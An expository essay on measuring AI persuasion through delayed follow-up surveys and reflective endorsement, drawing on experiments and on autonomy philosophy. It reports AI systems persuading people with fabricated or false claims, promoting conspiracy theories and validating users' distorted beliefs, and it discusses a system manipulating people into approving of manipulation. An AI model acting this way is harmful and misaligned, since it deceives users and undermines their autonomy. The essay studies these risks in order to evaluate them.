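# Delayed reflection and follow-up surveys as ground truth for AI persuasion evaluations

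## Judging AI persuasion after the fact

A persuasion evaluation measures how far an AI system changes people's beliefs, attitudes or choices. Universities, government institutes and AI developers run these evaluations, partly because regulation has begun to require them. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

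Studies of AI persuasion usually measure how far people move on an opinion scale. They don't show whether people moved for reasons they would accept or because the system deceived them. One proposal for finding out is to survey the same people again after they have had time to reflect, received new information or debated the other side. Their considered judgment would then be the ground truth, the reference answer against which researchers score a measurement or a model's behaviour.

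### The standard design

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. The treated group has a text conversation with an AI system instructed to argue for the statement. The other group, the active control, has a conversation of similar length about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the treated group's average final rating minus the control group's.

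*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed this pattern with statements about UK policy. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any gap between their final ratings comes from the conversations or from chance. The first rating mainly improves precision. Initial ratings vary far more from person to person than the effect of one conversation does, so adjusting for them removes much of the variation in final ratings. Survey researchers used to avoid asking the same question twice because they feared people would stick to their first answer to be consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six studies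 and found that repeated measurement mostly gave the same results, with much better precision. A later critique, *repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, objects that all six used convenience samples of rather professional survey-takers. AI persuasion studies commonly recruit from online panels too, so the objection matters less for them than for surveys of the general public.

The active control removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. This mattered a good deal in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) because half of its twelve topics concerned chatbots themselves. A pleasant chat about anything might have changed people's views on how chatbots should behave, so the control group talked to a chatbot about travel.

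In a hypothetical study, a town is considering a charge on cars that enter its centre, and an AI system argues in favour. The study's two groups both start at an average agreement of 40.

| | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Active control | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| Difference | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The immediate effect is 11 points, of which 4 remain after a month. The later effect divided by the immediate effect is the retention share:

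(46 − 42) / (52 − 41) = 4 / 11 ≈ 36%

The control group matters at both dates. Its average rose two points, perhaps because the local paper ran a favourable series. A researcher who looked only at the treated group would see a 12-point rise shrink to 6 and report that half the change had lasted.

Both effects also have to be measured in the same people, since those who answer a second survey may differ from those who drop out. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) therefore recalculated the immediate effect among the participants who came back. The share is unreliable when the immediate effect is small, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies noise. The invented 36% is close to the share the paper measured a month after real conversations.

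### What the effect size leaves out

Suppose researchers run the town study twice. In one version, the AI system correctly reports what happened to traffic in cities that introduced a charge. In the other, it makes up a hospital study about asthma. Both versions could produce exactly the figures in the table, because the calculation doesn't take into account what the system said. The retention share doesn't show whether the system told the truth either, since the effect of a correct explanation can fade within a week while the effect of a vivid fabrication lasts.

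In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size well within chance. The researchers' fact-checks classed about nine in ten of the theories as false, but the sizes of the two effects alone would not show which group the model had misled.

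A larger persuasive effect doesn't mean that people were better taught. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had 76,977 participants, models were most persuasive when prompted to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. Under that prompt, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. When the researchers told another model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion seems to depend on how much information the model appears to give, whether or not that information is true.

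Asking participants for their opinion straight after the conversation does not solve the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) even found that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

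*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) formalizes the idea of judging an AI system's conduct by how the person later views what happened. In the paper, τ is everything that happens over a period, including what the system does and how the person's beliefs and preferences change, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of that period, time T. The function D(τ; θ_T) measures dissatisfaction in hindsight. It is high when the person, looking back from time T, would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened. The system's conduct is acceptable on this count only if D stays below a set tolerance. The verdict depends on T, so a person might approve of the outcome at one month and regret it at one year. The paper leaves open how to measure D in practice, and a delayed survey is one candidate.

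*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) adds that people have preferences about how their preferences change. They may welcome learning but object to manipulation, even when both lead to the same opinion. A survey whose only question is "Are you happy with your present view?" would miss this difference. There is a separate philosophical literature on why a person's own approval should carry such authority.

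### Still held, approved of, or true

A follow-up can measure three separate things:

- **Persistence** is how much of the belief change remains. Researchers repeat the original rating and calculate the retention share.
- **Reflective endorsement** is the person's approval, on reflection, of the change in their belief and of the way it came about. It takes new questions, such as whether they are glad to have changed their mind and whether they accept how the AI system went about it.
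- **Accuracy** is whether the belief fits the evidence. The person's own opinion cannot settle this, so researchers need fact-checkers or a question with a known answer.

Interest in persistence predates research on AI persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley were asking in 1953 how long a response to persuasion lasts. Accuracy applies less widely than persistence or endorsement, because a claim such as "The town should charge cars" is neither true nor false, although the beliefs about traffic that support it can be. Kanwal and Tran also restrict accuracy to factual matters. They add a condition, separate from endorsement, that the system should not increase the expected factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences, and they exclude moral disagreement from it.

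Whether a belief lasts, whether it is true and whether the person approves of how they were persuaded can vary independently. A woman learns from a chatbot that grapefruit juice interferes with her medicine and is grateful, but has forgotten it a month later. The belief was true and she approved of the lesson, yet persistence is zero. A man accepts an invented study about crime, repeats it for years and recommends the chatbot to friends, so a false belief persists with his approval. A smoker becomes convinced that her habit is dangerous because the AI system posed as a nurse who had watched patients die. Her belief is true and it lasts, but she resents the pretence when she discovers it. A traveller finds out that a chatbot made up its stories about an airline's crashes and still cannot shake the feeling that the airline is unsafe. A voter drops his new opinion after hearing the other side,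 but still thinks the original conversation was fair. His opinion changed because he thought further, but a retention share would count this the same way as forgetting.

Some of these combinations occur in real use. Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 instances in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality that the assistant had validated. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. In about 50 other instances, users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A fact-check would have found little wrong with these messages, because the problem was that the words did not feel like the users' own.

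The believers are an awkward case for using approval as the test, but not yet a decisive one. The proposal concerns approval after reflection, and the researchers could see only what users wrote within the same conversation. Those users may not have had time to reflect, and their approval was uninformed because nobody had systematically shown them the evidence against their new belief.

### Ground truth or one more proxy

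There are many measures of AI persuasion, and they disagree. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested the same fifteen models with nine published automated methods, most of which use another language model in place of the person being persuaded. The average rank correlation among the eight methods that gave reliable scores was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The nine methods ranked seven different models first. The researchers had no gold standard, so they could not say which method was right. They note that even close agreement would not have proved that the methods measured persuasion.

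Later judgment could easily become a tenth entry on that list, another convenient proxy that tends to vary with what researchers care about. To work as ground truth for legitimate influence, it has to depend on how the influence worked, not just on how far people moved or how much they enjoyed the conversation. It also has to be somewhat independent of that influence. A persuader that can change someone's belief may also change their opinion of the persuader, in which case a deceived person's approval is another effect of the deception. Answers should be stable from one week to the next, and if they change with the delay, researchers need a reason to prefer one delay over another. Finally, researchers need a reason to trust later judgment where it conflicts with other evidence. A person is a strong authority on whether they accept how they were treated, but a fact-checker is a better authority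 on whether a quoted statistic exists.

Psychologists have faced the same problem. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" that researchers check against psychiatrists' ratings. A psychiatrist may have based a rating on seeing the patient straighten a desk blotter, so the ratings are not obviously better than the test, even though researchers treat them as the criterion. Where no criterion is fully adequate, Cronbach and Meehl recommend collecting many kinds of evidence on whether a measure behaves as it should if it captures the quality in question. They do accept a poor criterion as a starting point. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of warmth, then came to rely on thermometers instead because they proved much more consistent. Later judgment might likewise serve as a rough reference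 for AI persuasion until researchers find something better.

A known-groups test checks whether a measure separates groups already known to differ. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes toward the church, tested on church members and people who did not attend. If the two groups had scored alike, there would have been serious reason to doubt the scale. For later judgment, the known groups are people who had an honest conversation and people who had a deceptive one. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second approve a month later, approval passes the test, but figures of 70% and 68% would mean it doesn't separate the groups.

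At a minimum, a follow-up survey's scores should differ between people who were deceived and people who weren't. Bland, in *Exercise*, discusses a questionnaire whose scores differ between people with and without heart failure. The difference is evidence that the questionnaire measures quality of life, as intended, but it does not validate it as a measure of heart disease. Similarly, deception is only one way for influence to go wrong, and some people may knowingly forgive it. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a rough match between scores and groups, and would be suspicious of a perfect one.

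The second experiment by Costello and colleagues, which had 814 participants and used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, provides nearly the pair of groups this test needs. Fact-checks rated 22.8% of the model's claims as clearly false when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 4.5% when it argued against one. Belief moved by similar amounts, 11.9 and 12.9 points respectively, so effect size doesn't distinguish the two groups. Ratings given right after the conversation do worse, because participants thought the arguments for the conspiracy theories were stronger and more informative, and saw no difference in bias.

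This pair is flawed, however, because one group heard a suspicion they partly held confirmed and the other heard it challenged. A later gap in approval could therefore reflect flattery and contradiction as much as honesty. In a third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 5.9%, but the rise in belief also shrank, to about 4.6 points. Comparing those participants with the misled group from the second experiment keeps the direction of argument constant, but the size of the effect then differs. A clean known-groups test needs two groups who heard the same side of the same question and changed their beliefs by the same amount, one through honest argument and the other through deception.

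## Reflective endorsement as a test of legitimate influence

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described one drug addict who hates his craving and fights it, and another who is glad of it and would try to revive it if it faded. Their cravings may be equally strong and have the same effect on what they do. Frankfurt located the difference in their second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The unwilling addict takes the drug even though he does not want to act on his craving.

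Two participants may each move 11 points toward supporting a town's traffic charge, and one may welcome the change while the other feels manipulated. Their scores on an opinion scale would show the same shift, so researchers have to ask them how they feel about it. Asking also means researchers don't have to decide for everyone which kinds of influence are acceptable. People disagree about this, and some pay a coach to shout at them while others would find that intolerable.

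### Four conditions and four survey questions

Frankfurt's condition is that a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. She meets it in the town study if she wants her new support for the charge to govern what she does. A survey could ask:

> When you vote on the charge, do you want your present opinion to decide your vote, or would you rather it had no influence on you?

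Frankfurt was writing about desires, and his account fits beliefs less well. A father may badly want to believe that his son is innocent, but wanting to believe it gives him no reason to think it is true. A person's approval of their own factual belief has to be based on the grounds for the belief and how they formed it, not on how pleasant it is to hold.

Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), defined autonomy as a capacity. An autonomous person can reflect critically on her preferences and desires, and can accept them or try to change them in the light of her higher-order preferences and values. She might approve of an opinion that she could not give up if she tried, so the question needs two parts:

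> Does your current opinion of the charge fit with what matters most to you? If you decided it didn't, could you change it?

People are probably poor judges of the second part. Researchers would learn more by giving them good reasons to reconsider and watching what happens.

John Christman added the history of the desire. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception and free of influences that inhibit self-reflection. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he recast the condition as an absence of alienation: on reflecting about how she came to be as she is, she would not repudiate the result. Participants can only answer a question about this after researchers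 have told them what happened:

> You have now seen the AI system's instructions and which of its claims were false. Knowing this, do you accept your current opinion as your own, or do you want to disown it?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler were concerned with welfare. In *Nudge* (2008), they argued that people who design choices for others should steer them toward options that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". The matching question is:

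> Are you better off for having had this conversation than you would have been without it?

The smoker whom the fake nurse frightened could say yes to this and still condemn the method.

The choice of condition also changes how researchers should score the answers. Christman's condition requires only that the person not reject the influence. Suppose that after disclosure, 35% of participants approve of how the AI system changed their minds, 45% don't mind and 20% reject it. The influence is legitimate for 35% of participants if legitimacy requires approval, but for 80% if it requires only the absence of rejection. Researchers need to include "don't mind" as an answer and decide how to count it before they see the data.

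### When the influence changes the judge

Suppose the AI system invents its hospital study about asthma, and in the same conversation argues that the climate emergency leaves no time for scruples about evidence. A month later, the researchers tell a participant that the study never existed. She replies that people needed a shock. She knows what happened and approves, but the conversation that persuaded her to support the charge may also have persuaded her to tolerate the invention.

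The manipulated-endorser objection is that influence can alter the standards by which a person judges it. This problem is deeper than uninformed approval, which disclosure can fix by telling deceived people the truth.

Alfred Mele illustrated the objection in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works long hours because she has come to value her work above almost everything. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. When Beth now reflects on her devotion to philosophy, she endorses it as fully as Ann does. If endorsement at the time of asking were enough for autonomy, the two women would be equally autonomous, which seems wrong.

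Christman replies that a person's approval of an attitude must survive learning how she came to hold it. Once Beth learns about the brainwashers, she may well feel that her ambition is not hers. This requirement works well for ordinary deception, because many people who relied on an invented study will object when they find out. It also works for some changes in standards. The participant who excuses the invention can ask herself when she stopped caring about evidence, and she may disapprove of what she finds.

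But she has to judge that answer by some standard, and the conversation may have shaped that standard too. If every standard must have a history free of improper influence, and she needs another standard to check that history, the checking never ends. Frankfurt faced a similar regress, since one can ask whether a person endorses her second-order desires, then her third-order ones. He thought a decisive commitment could stop it, but a skilful manipulator could also produce one.

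Dworkin and Christman stop the regress by placing conditions on the reflection itself. In the 1970s, Dworkin required "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has subverted the person's critical faculties through, for example, hypnosis or subliminal influence. Christman similarly requires minimal rationality and undistorted reflection. These conditions are reasonable, but they apply whether or not the person approves of them. Someone else has to decide what counts as a distortion, so the test no longer rests on her approval alone.

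An experiment can partly measure whether a persuasive conversation changes how people judge its influence, because the active control group never had that conversation. Researchers could show control participants the same transcript, with the false claims marked, and ask whether they would accept being influenced in this way. If 60% of the persuaded group excuse the invented study and only 25% of the control group do, the conversation has made people more lenient. It may have loosened their standards, or they may be defending an opinion they now hold. Either way, their approval is weak evidence that the influence was legitimate. A small gap would be reassuring, but reading a persuasive conversation is different from having one, and the comparison can't detect standards that both groups have developed over years of using AI.

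The objection is also weaker against a short experiment than against prolonged use. Fifteen minutes of argument about a parking policy is unlikely to change someone's idea of fair persuasion, but months of daily conversation with an AI companion might.

Even where the objection applies, rejection can remain informative, because people who reject the influence after disclosure do so despite the manipulator's efforts to win their approval. If 90% of people approve after an honest conversation and 60% after a manipulative one, approval is only 1.5 times as likely after honesty as after manipulation (90/60), but rejection is four times as likely after manipulation as after honesty (40/10). With rates like these, rejection is stronger evidence of manipulation than approval is of honesty. People may still reject honest influence because they are embarrassed at having changed their minds, or because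 a later persuader turned them against the honest one.

### Earlier and later selves

Even when a change in values isn't manipulative, it can be unclear whose approval counts. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences, such as having a child, that can change what people care about in ways they couldn't have imagined beforehand. In one example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who accepted are delighted and tell you that you can't understand until you try it. Their approval is sincere and informed, but it is based on tastes they acquired by becoming vampires.

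Paul and Sunstein applied this problem to the "as judged by themselves" standard in a 2019 paper. Someone pushed toward a transformative choice may approve afterwards only because the push changed her values. Sunstein had already acknowledged a milder version: when people have no settled preference and would be content with whatever they were steered into, the standard doesn't pick out one answer. With a navigation app, it is easy to tell whether people judge themselves better off, because the app helps them reach a destination they had chosen.

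Richard Pettigrew's solution, set out in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) and applied to nudges in a later paper, is to give weight to a person's values at different times. The value of a possible life is a weighted average of how her selves in that life would rate it:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

Here u₁ is the earlier self's rating and u₂ is the later self's. For example, a woman might join a strict religious community after months of discussion with a chatbot. Her present self rates that life 2 out of 10, but once converted she would rate it 9. If she stays as she is, both selves would rate her life 7. With equal weights, joining scores 5.5 and staying scores 7. If her earlier self gets only a quarter of the weight, joining scores 7.25 and staying still scores 7.

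A follow-up survey that asks only the later self sets w₁, the earlier self's weight, to zero, usually unintentionally. Giving the earlier self all the weight is no better, because then nobody could legitimately learn to care about something new. If a man raised to despise his neighbours befriended one and changed his mind, his earlier judgment would make the change illegitimate. Surveys can't determine the weights, only collect both judgments, by asking people before the conversation what kinds of influence they would accept and afterwards what they think of the influence they received. The weights matter only when the answers conflict, and a researcher who then reports only the later one takes a side in an open philosophical dispute.

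A person's earlier self can also set terms for how her opinion may be influenced without deciding what that opinion should be. Before the conversation, she might say that she wants to hear the best case on each side and is willing to accept whatever conclusion it leads her to. She hasn't approved her later opinion in advance, since she doesn't know what it will be. If the system then fabricates evidence, it has broken her terms, whatever she comes to think of the result.

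### Approval in a survey and approval under ideal conditions

A survey measures actual endorsement, which is what a person said on the day she was asked. Most of these theories are about idealised endorsement, which is what she would say if she were well informed, unhurried and thinking clearly. Using survey answers as evidence of idealised endorsement therefore needs an argument.

It starts from an assumption that a later judgment is better than an earlier one. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle is a precise version of this. If P₀ is the probability a person gives to a claim X now and P₁ is the probability she will give it later, the principle requires that:

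P₀(X | P₁(X) = p) = p

In words, if she learned that she would later be 80% confident that the charge reduces traffic, she should be 80% confident now. That is sensible if she expects traffic counts to convince her, but absurd if she expects to be hypnotized into the belief.

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Abram Demski treats the reflection principle as a special case of endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's judgment on a question if she expects that she would adopt his belief upon learning it. The reflection principle is the case where Bob is Alice's future self. Demski thinks the principle is unrealistic for humans because they forget things, and he would not defer to himself a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday. People are also sometimes drunk, dreaming or exhausted, and the law may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk. Forgetting is a particular problem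 for delayed surveys, because a participant who no longer remembers the AI system's arguments is less able to judge them than she was on the day.

Theories of idealised preference specify the conditions under which a judgment deserves authority. *Recognising the importance of preference change* lists rational reflection, full information, freedom from pressure and enough time as the usual conditions. Researchers can imitate several of these, and can also expose participants to opposing views, which reflection on a public question seems to need.

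| Condition | How a study can imitate it | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Researchers disclose the AI system's instructions and correct its false claims | Nobody has checked some claims, or thought of some objections |
| Time | Researchers repeat the survey days or months later | Participants forget the conversation instead of thinking about it |
| Calm | Participants answer in private and gain nothing from either answer | Participants are angry or ashamed at having been fooled |
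| Opposing views | Participants hear the other side or talk to people who disagree | The other side is misleading too |

Deliberative polls are designed to meet most of these conditions at once. No study meets them fully, and meeting one more closely may make another harder to meet. A long delay gives participants time to think, but they forget some of the information in the meantime. Disclosure gives them more information but may make them less calm.

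The choice of conditions is open to dispute. *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that a preference for calm and rational reflection is itself a preference, and not everyone shares it. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge at emotional moments, and the paper cites evidence that emotional choices can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A person who decides at a funeral to make peace with her brother may not want a researcher to wait until she has cooled down. A faint wish to be more reflective also shouldn't automatically override something she strongly wants.

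Survey answers are also hard to interpret. The same paper cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that one can't infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour without making normative assumptions. Approval in a survey is similarly ambiguous. Someone who excuses an invented study may have permissive standards and apply them correctly, or may have strict standards but not have understood what happened. Researchers can narrow this down by checking whether she understood the disclosure and asking for her reasons, but they still have to decide which reasons show a mistake.

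### Standards that do not wait for approval

A different approach is to judge the influence by how it worked, whatever the person later thinks of it. On this view, a lie is objectionable when someone tells it, even if the listener later forgives it, since forgiveness implies that the lie was wrong. *Recognising the importance of preference change* draws on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence violates autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Sunstein also defines manipulation by how it works, as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He uses a separate standard for whether an influence left people better off.

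Standards of this kind, like fact-checks of the belief itself, have a clear advantage in the case of the manipulated endorser, because a persuader can't pass them by winning over the person it deceived. They also let researchers assess a conversation without waiting a month. But someone has to write the standards, and hard cases still arise in applying them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, counts appeals to emotion as legitimate if they are accurate and relevant. Suppose an AI system arguing for the traffic charge gives a detailed and accurate account of a real child's asthma attack. Whether the story is relevant or exploitative depends partly on how typical the case is and partly on what listeners think they are owed. Listeners' considered reactions are useful evidence of what they think they are owed.

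Demski doesn't accept that approval or any short list of rules fully defines legitimacy. He separates endorsement, a person's estimate of what counts as good reasoning, from legitimacy, what she ought to endorse. People have endorsed bad reasoning before, so they can suspect that they are doing so now. An AI system that searched for whatever people would endorse most strongly would probably find a flaw in their judgment and exploit it. Worse, a system that treats all future feedback as legitimate has an incentive to manipulate people into approving of the manipulation. Demski proposes that the system discount approval it obtained by illegitimate means, which requires some grasp of legitimacy beyond the approval itself.

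Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values, though he remains open to a simple theory. His list of dozens of relevant features includes valid logic, credible assumptions, resistance to attempts at disproof, a fair chance for others to object, and reasoning that isn't aimed at a predetermined conclusion. The standard persuasion experiment violates this last condition even when every claim in the conversation is true, because researchers instruct the AI system to argue for one side. Demski allows that motivated reasoning can be acceptable if the person also weighs equally determined reasoning for the other side. That is a reason to show participants the opposing case before treating their approval as considered.

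Such a rich concept gives researchers no obvious way to score a conversation. A comment under the essay adds that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that following different ones could lead to mutually disagreeable results. A survey does produce a number, but the number reflects only the features that participants noticed and cared about. It seems most reasonable to treat approval after disclosure as one piece of evidence about legitimacy, and to count a proven fabrication against the influence even when the person doesn't mind it.

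### Developers' published standards

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues describe acceptable reliance on Claude as reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone wants a piece of code and has no wish to learn to write it. They define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This is close to Christman's condition, with consent in place of non-rejection. As a rule of thumb, they treat it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude expects a person to be upset on learning how it tried to influence them.

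All of these are idealised or predicted judgments. The model has to estimate during a conversation what the person would think, and a follow-up survey could show how often such estimates are right. Askell and colleagues also define manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and tell Claude never to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Using such a technique would break these rules even if the user were grateful for it.

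OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In the October 2025 version, a model must not covertly pursue goals that materially influence its content "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level", unless it has explicit instructions to do so. The relevant authority may be OpenAI, the developer of an app or the user. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI accepts this but notes that the user may not know about the instruction. The developer's consent does not mean that the user, whose opinion the model may change, endorses the influence. OpenAI adds, however, that some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies.

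OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The changes included clearer principles for teenagers and for handling false premises. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI described the aim as helping users "make their own best decisions" without steering them toward an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

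Of these commitments, the closest to a delayed survey was about OpenAI's video app Sora. When the app launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel their lives were better than if they had not used it. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) carries a notice that Sora has not been available since April 26, 2026. Altman's standard specifies a delay, a comparison with life without the product and a consequence for failure, which is more than most philosophical versions offer. But it only requires a majority, so the app could pass even if nearly half of its users regretted using it, whereas Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman asked whether an influence was acceptable to the particular person who underwent it.

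## Delayed follow-ups and how long belief change lasts

Most follow-ups to AI persuasion experiments measure whether the belief change lasts and don't ask whether participants approve of it. Researchers have run them two weeks to ten months later, and the share of the immediate effect that remained ranged from all of it to about a seventh.

### The first month

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects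 such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants (89%) rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

When the chatbot in Teng and colleagues' study argued for leniency, its effect held steady over the two weeks, although they describe the effect as growing. The average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up, but ratings of the control acts also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting that decline leaves an effect of 0.47 points on both dates, a retention share of about 100%.

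Another weakness of the design is that people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, which would look like persuasion here because the chatbot always argued toward the middle. The control acts had an average rating near the middle, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Choosing the direction of argument at random would have avoided the problem.

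*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also reports a retention share of about 100% after 14 days, in 400 participants. The study measured intellectual humility, a person's readiness to accept that their own views may be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points on both dates. The study detected no decay, but the 95% confidence interval for the loss extends to 0.091 points, so the effect could have shrunk by nearly half.

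A larger experiment did find that the effect partly faded after three weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot platform and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. One week's task was to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some participants a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations among 2,922 people, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101 among 2,504, about 60% of the original. Both groups had discussed social media, so the effect comes from the one-sided presentation rather than time spent on the subject.

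In their 2025 experiments on UK policy, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up one set of participants after a month. GPT-4o had shifted their views by 8.8 points in one conversation and by 9.0 points in another, on a wider range of issues. A month later, 3.2 points (36%) of the first shift and 3.8 points (42%) of the second remained.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message moved them by 6.1 points that day, and 3.0 points of that remained a month later. Conversation's lead over the message therefore shrank from about 2.8 points to 0.2. With only the same-day survey, conversation would have seemed much more persuasive than the message.

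### Two ways to calculate what remains

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) shows that the retention figure can depend on the method. In its election experiments, Americans were randomly assigned to talk with an AI system that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. About 84% answered a follow-up survey more than a month later. When Lin and colleagues compared the two groups again, 26% of the original difference in candidate preference remained, and the remaining difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

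Their preregistered method, which they had committed to before collecting the data, gave 34%. It follows individuals instead of groups. Let t₀ be a person's rating before the conversation, t₁ the rating right after it and t₂ the rating at follow-up. The researchers fitted this equation:

t₂ − t₀ = a + b(t₁ − t₀) + c·t₀

The persistence coefficient b is the share of a person's immediate change that remains at the follow-up. If b is 0.34, someone who moved 10 points further than another person with the same starting opinion should still be 3.4 points further at the follow-up.

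This method detects small lasting effects more reliably than comparing the groups does. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, it found a significant result in 85% of cases, compared with 41%. But the simulations assume that all immediate change lasts equally well, whatever caused it. In a real experiment, some people change their answer because writing about the election made them think, and they might have done so whichever system they talked to.

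Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They accept this limitation, explaining that the coefficient captures lasting change from any source and is not a causal effect of the conversation. The 26% figure, though imprecise, is therefore the one to compare with other retention shares.

### Conspiracy theories and misconceptions

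The best-known early evidence of lasting AI persuasion is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory by responding to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was undiminished two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

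*Just the Facts* (2026) has since repeated the immediate result, with belief falling 13.1 points further than in the control group.

Researchers have also found lasting effects on ordinary misconceptions. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared discussing a misconception with an AI system, reading a textbook passage about it and having a neutral chat. Two months later, belief in the misconception was 20 points lower after the AI dialogue than after the neutral chat, and 12 points lower after the textbook passage. The 8-point difference between the dialogue and the textbook was no longer statistically reliable, so, as in the UK policy experiment, talking with an AI system had no clear long-term advantage over reading.

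Factual beliefs may hold up better than policy opinions because one fact can permanently weaken an argument. Someone who learns that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point has an answer whenever she hears that burning jet fuel could not have brought down the World Trade Center. An opinion about a car charge depends on many considerations, and people keep hearing new ones in the news. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the studies also differ in who took part and how strongly they held their initial beliefs.

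Correcting one belief doesn't reliably change how people judge the next case. Costello and colleagues tested this after two attacks on political figures. Some participants had talked with an AI system that argued against conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump. After a second attempt two months later, their odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it were about half those of other participants. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, 872 people returned for a similar follow-up. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on their beliefs about an attack on a church, although their general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

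People can keep a corrected belief without getting better at judging new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks. The AI system corrected their mistakes during the conversations, but they didn't become better at telling true from false on their own.
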